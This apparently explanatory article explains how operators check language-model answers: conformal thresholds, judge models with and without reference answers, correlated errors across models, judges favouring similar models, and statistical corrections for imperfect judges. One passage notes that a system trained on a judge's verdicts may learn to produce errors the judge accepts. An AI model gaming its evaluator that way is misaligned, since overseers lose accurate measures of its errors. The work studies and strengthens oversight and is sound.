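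Self-consistent errors are a particular problem for agreement-based scores because they always get the highest score. Suppose 8% of the calibration questions get the same wrong answer every time. Any threshold that allows the system to answer at all also allows those errors, so the system can keep errors below 5% only by refusing every question, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the system useless.

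The guarantee also depends on answers being marked correctly. For a dataset with long answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had a language model rate how well each answer matched the key. They chose a cut-off score that gave the wrong mark in four of 100 hand-checked cases, and calculated that the true error rate could be about five percentage points higher than the measured one. A 5% limit on the measured error rate could therefore allow a true rate of up to about 10%.

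The most demanding assumption is that future questions resemble the calibration set. Statisticians call this exchangeability, meaning that the order of the questions, old and new together, carries no information. Real use often breaks this assumption, as when customers start asking about a new product or a chatbot built for shopkeepers begins to take questions from tenants. Kamath and colleagues found that answers at the same confidence can be right much less often on unfamiliar material, so a threshold set on familiar questions would let through far too many errors.

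A change in the facts can break the assumption even if people keep asking the same questions. If a rule changes in April, a calibration set from March contains the old answer, and the system can pass its own check while giving everyone the wrong rule. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* advises operators to recalibrate thresholds on questions from their own field before releasing a system. They also need to recalibrate whenever the questions, the facts or the model change, and each time somebody has to find the right answers.

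## Using one model to check another

Operators often use a second language model to do much of the work of checking answers. This judge model reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early and influential paper on the practice, justified it mainly on the grounds that human ratings are slow and expensive. Simple programs can't replace those ratings because they can't grade open-ended answers. Judge models are far more reliable when they are given the right answer, and without it they miss many of the mistakes they would have made themselves.

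### With and without the right answer

In the easier setup, which *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes, the operator gives the judge a question, the system's answer and a reference answer. If the system answered that a museum opened in 1987 and the reference is "1986", the judge only has to compare two short texts. SimpleQA's grader works this way, and so did Oumi's accuracy test of AI Overviews.

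Without a reference answer, the judge has to recall or work out the correct answer itself. A prompt printed in *VerifyBench* (2025) gives the judge a math problem and a proposed solution, and requires it to finish with "Final Judgment: Yes/No". If the first model answered a question wrongly because it was too hard, it may well be too hard for the judge, which can then rely only on how plausible the answer looks. Operators can also give the judge a source to compare with the answer, which helps if the source contains the relevant facts.

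Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tried all three setups on the same answers. They used 755 questions about a type of solar cell, many of which asked for a count, a median or a trend across many papers, and computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 device records. Six versions of a question-answering system gave 4,530 answers, only 20.4% of them right. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged them:

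| What the judge saw with each answer | Correct verdicts | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reference answer | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Question and retrieved material | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Question only | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The 84.9% is only 5.3 percentage points higher than the 79.6% a judge would have scored by rejecting every answer. About 38% of the answers that Claude accepted without a reference were wrong.

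The retrieved material barely helped, since eight passages can't establish a median across hundreds of papers. It also helped little with questions about a single paper, where Claude still accepted 30% of the wrong answers. A paper may report results for several devices, so a system can easily quote a real number from the wrong device.

The version that queried the database directly was the most accurate of the six, but it also produced the most convincing mistakes. For example, some of its queries calculated a mean instead of a median. Without a reference, Claude accepted 46.6% of this version's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the versions that searched text. When Claude could see the queries and their results, it accepted 26.0%.

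A judge model can estimate overall accuracy correctly even when many of its verdicts on individual answers are wrong. Given the retrieved material, Claude estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure, because it accepted about as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones. Smaller judges did much worse. Without a reference, Qwen3-14B, which had also written the answers, gave its highest rating to the system with no search, which was right only 4.2% of the time.

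These questions were unusually hard to judge. Having a reference made a much smaller difference in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), where 11 judges averaged 79.1% accuracy with one and 72.3% without.

Checking against a source can work well when the source covers the question. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes software that split medical answers into claims, checked each claim and corrected those it rejected. An audit confirmed 284 hallucinations in the first drafts, but errors in only 32 of the final answers (1.7%). The project cost about $50. However, fewer than half of the claims the software rejected were wrong, and its corrections introduced a third of the remaining errors.

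### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model can catch an error that the first one repeats every time, but only if it doesn't make the same error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same errors. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often both picked the same wrong option.

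One set of results, from the HELM leaderboard, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. Another set, from Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of those models were both wrong, they agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and found that the models tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

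Models agreed more on wrong answers if they came from the same company, had the same base architecture, were similar in size or were more accurate. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 percentage points to this agreement, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed.

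Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because errors that matched the judge's own were marked correct. They underrated more accurate models because right answers were marked wrong whenever the judge had answered the question incorrectly.

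Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that had to assess written answers without a reference. Nine judges graded 39 models. To measure how similar a judge was to the model it graded, the researchers compared their choices on multiple-choice versions of the questions:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

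Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of two-option questions agree 82% of the time. If two models with that accuracy agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5.

Judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama got 51% on the multiple-choice questions and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. The correlation between similarity and score, controlling for accuracy, was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Preventing a model from judging its own answers is therefore not enough to make the judging fair.

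The models in both studies are now old, but newer research has found the same pattern. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias in LLM Judges*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from six families and found that pairs failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions would explain. Pairs that shared more failures also tended to be worse at judging each other. The correlation between shared failures and a judge's tendency to approve too much was about 0.5.

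*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the evidence for excess agreement. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues. Models can give the same wrong answer because a question is hard or because one wrong option is especially plausible. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each answer option, much of the excess correlation in the HELM and Hugging Face results disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If every model has learned the same misconception, this method treats the question as hard and doesn't detect excess agreement. Jo and colleagues could not determine whether difficulty or shared misconceptions explained the agreement in HELM.

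An operator who relies on agreement between two models will let their shared errors through, whatever the cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, because a differently trained judge is less likely to help if the models err because the questions are hard.

### How shared errors pass a check

Suppose, for illustration, that a model errs on 10% of questions. If an independent checker shares one in ten of those errors, 1% of all answers will be wrong and still pass the check. With a checker that shares six in ten, the figure rises to 6%. Kim and colleagues measured their 60% only on questions that both models got wrong, so a checker that correctly answers half of the questions the first model missed would share about 30% of its errors.

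Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

$$\text{shared acceptance} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10%, both models accept the same false claim 1% of the time when the correlation is zero, and 6% of the time when it is 0.56, as in the example above.

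Choosing a judge from another company may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read the activations of 15 open models as they processed true and false claims. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula helps explain why the benefit is limited. If both error rates are 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared acceptance from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the judge's error rate while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 2.9%, so a more accurate judge from the same family can be the better choice.

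Gorbett and colleagues also detected some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. Two models that accept both claims must share an error. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared errors, but it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

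Adding more judges has similar limits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, they are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 judges were worth only about two votes on a similar measure. The answer key in both studies was the majority opinion of a group of people who often disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable minority views.

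Mathematics problems have clearer answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 of them to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have solved those.

A second model can find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

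### Correcting a judge's count

An operator who knows how often a judge makes mistakes can correct its total. In this setting, sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of right answers that it passes. If the true error rate is $e$, the judge flags

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity}\times e + (1-\text{specificity})(1-e)$$

Solving for $e$ gives

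$$e = \frac{\text{observed}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose a judge model flags 12% of answers as wrong. If it flags 80% of wrong answers (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of right ones (its specificity), the corrected error rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 9.3%. In 1,000 answers, the judge would flag about 75 of the 93 wrong ones, miss about 18, and also flag about 45 right ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on imperfect screening tests.

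People have to label some answers to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and a small number of labels leaves a lot of uncertainty. With labels for 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, the margin of error on the corrected error rate of 9.3% is about 5 percentage points, even if the judge has graded millions of answers. Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers without using the judge would give a margin of about 4 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is better than human labels alone, based on the judge's accuracy and the true error rate.

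Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine many machine verdicts with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for averages, medians and other statistics, and it requires no assumptions about how the model makes its predictions. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives this version for an average:

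$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} g \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (Z-\lambda g)$$

The judge's verdict $g$ and the human verdict $Z$ are each 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. There are $U$ answers with only a judge's verdict and $L$ with both, and $\lambda$ controls how much weight the judge's verdicts get.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the judge flags 12% of 10,000 unchecked answers as wrong. People check another 200 answers and find 19 wrong, while the judge flags 25 of the same 200. The judge therefore overcounts by 6 in 200, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the error rate is 9%.

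For the judge in the earlier example, the best value of $\lambda$ is about 0.6. With 200 human labels, using the judge at this value reduces the margin of error from about 4 points to about 3. Reaching 3 points without the judge would take about 360 labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

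The method assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers the operator wants to measure. Lee and colleagues show that the results can be biased when this isn't true, for example if an old labelled set has a higher share of wrong answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction can adjust for that difference as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both may change when the system changes, as Claude's very different results on database answers and text-based answers show. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend calibrating each judge separately for each model it grades.

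Neither method can make up for a very poor judge. In the solar-cell test, Qwen3-14B without a reference flagged 54.3% of wrong answers but also 41.1% of right ones. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, which is only 0.13, so any sampling error in the observed rate becomes more than seven times larger.

### What a spot check can miss

Many operators simply read a few dozen answers now and then. If 2% of answers are wrong, 50 random checks find no errors 36% of the time (0.98^50). For a 95% chance of finding at least one, an operator needs 149 checks:

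$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

A small sample with no disagreements is weak evidence of a low error rate. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that a second check agreed with the original verdict on all 40 items. That result is consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 7%, so it can't support a claimed error rate near 0.5%. The paper calls the result "not verification but a second model's agreement" because the second checker was also a language model.

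A judge can help human reviewers find more errors in the same number of spot checks. If 2% of answers are wrong, a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 6.5% of all answers, and about a quarter of those are wrong. A reviewer who reads 50 flagged answers finds about 12 errors on average, compared with one in 50 answers chosen at random. But this reviewer never sees the errors the judge accepted. Only about 0.4% of accepted answers are wrong, so a reviewer would have to check about 700 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

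### Can judges replace people?

Judge models can read every answer a system gives, which human reviewers rarely have time to do, and they often agree with people. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched human ones on 92.8% of 3,313 items. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a judge matched human labels on 92.67% of 300 answers, and the people labelling them could see a reference answer. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an early finding that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

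If a judge model agrees closely with people when it is given a reference answer, that is poor evidence of how well it judges without one. The judge and the people can also agree and both be wrong, because a model trained on human writing can share the popular misconceptions of the people who labeled the test answers.

The more serious objection is that an operator who replaces all human checking with a judge has no independent way to measure the share of errors the judge catches. Errors that the system and the judge share then go unreported. If a developer also uses the judge's verdicts as a training reward, the system may learn to produce more of the errors that the judge accepts, much as training on human ratings made some models' wrong answers more convincing.

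This is a strong reason not to rely on a judge alone, but a judge can still be useful alongside human labels. A few hundred labels cost little compared with running a large service, and they make the judge's verdicts on all the other answers much more useful. People can't realistically check some answers by reading, such as a median across hundreds of solar-cell papers, and Han and colleagues needed a database to find the right answers.

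### Checks outside the model

A check is independent of a language model if its mistakes have different causes from the model's. A database lookup can be independent, as when a lawyer looks up a citation, and so can a calculation from measured data.

Running code is another independent check. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that 55% of the module names that models invented for the programming language Rust came from more than one model. A second model could easily approve an invented name, but the program won't compile if the module doesn't exist. Chen's test graded the mathematics answers with programs and ran the code that models wrote, so its count of shared failures didn't depend on a judge model.

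*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes had since become known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Asking all three models would therefore have added little to asking one, and only the outcomes could reveal the errors they shared. Outcomes come too late for anyone who has already acted on a forecast.

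Independent checks are sometimes wrong too. Six of the 755 computed answers about solar cells relied on suspect records, many of them from papers that had tested cells in dim light. Chen's original grading program misread long answers and got one model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points. In both cases the researchers could trace the fault, and Chen regraded the stored answers without running the models again. A correct calculation can also answer the wrong question, as the database queries did when they returned a mean instead of a median.
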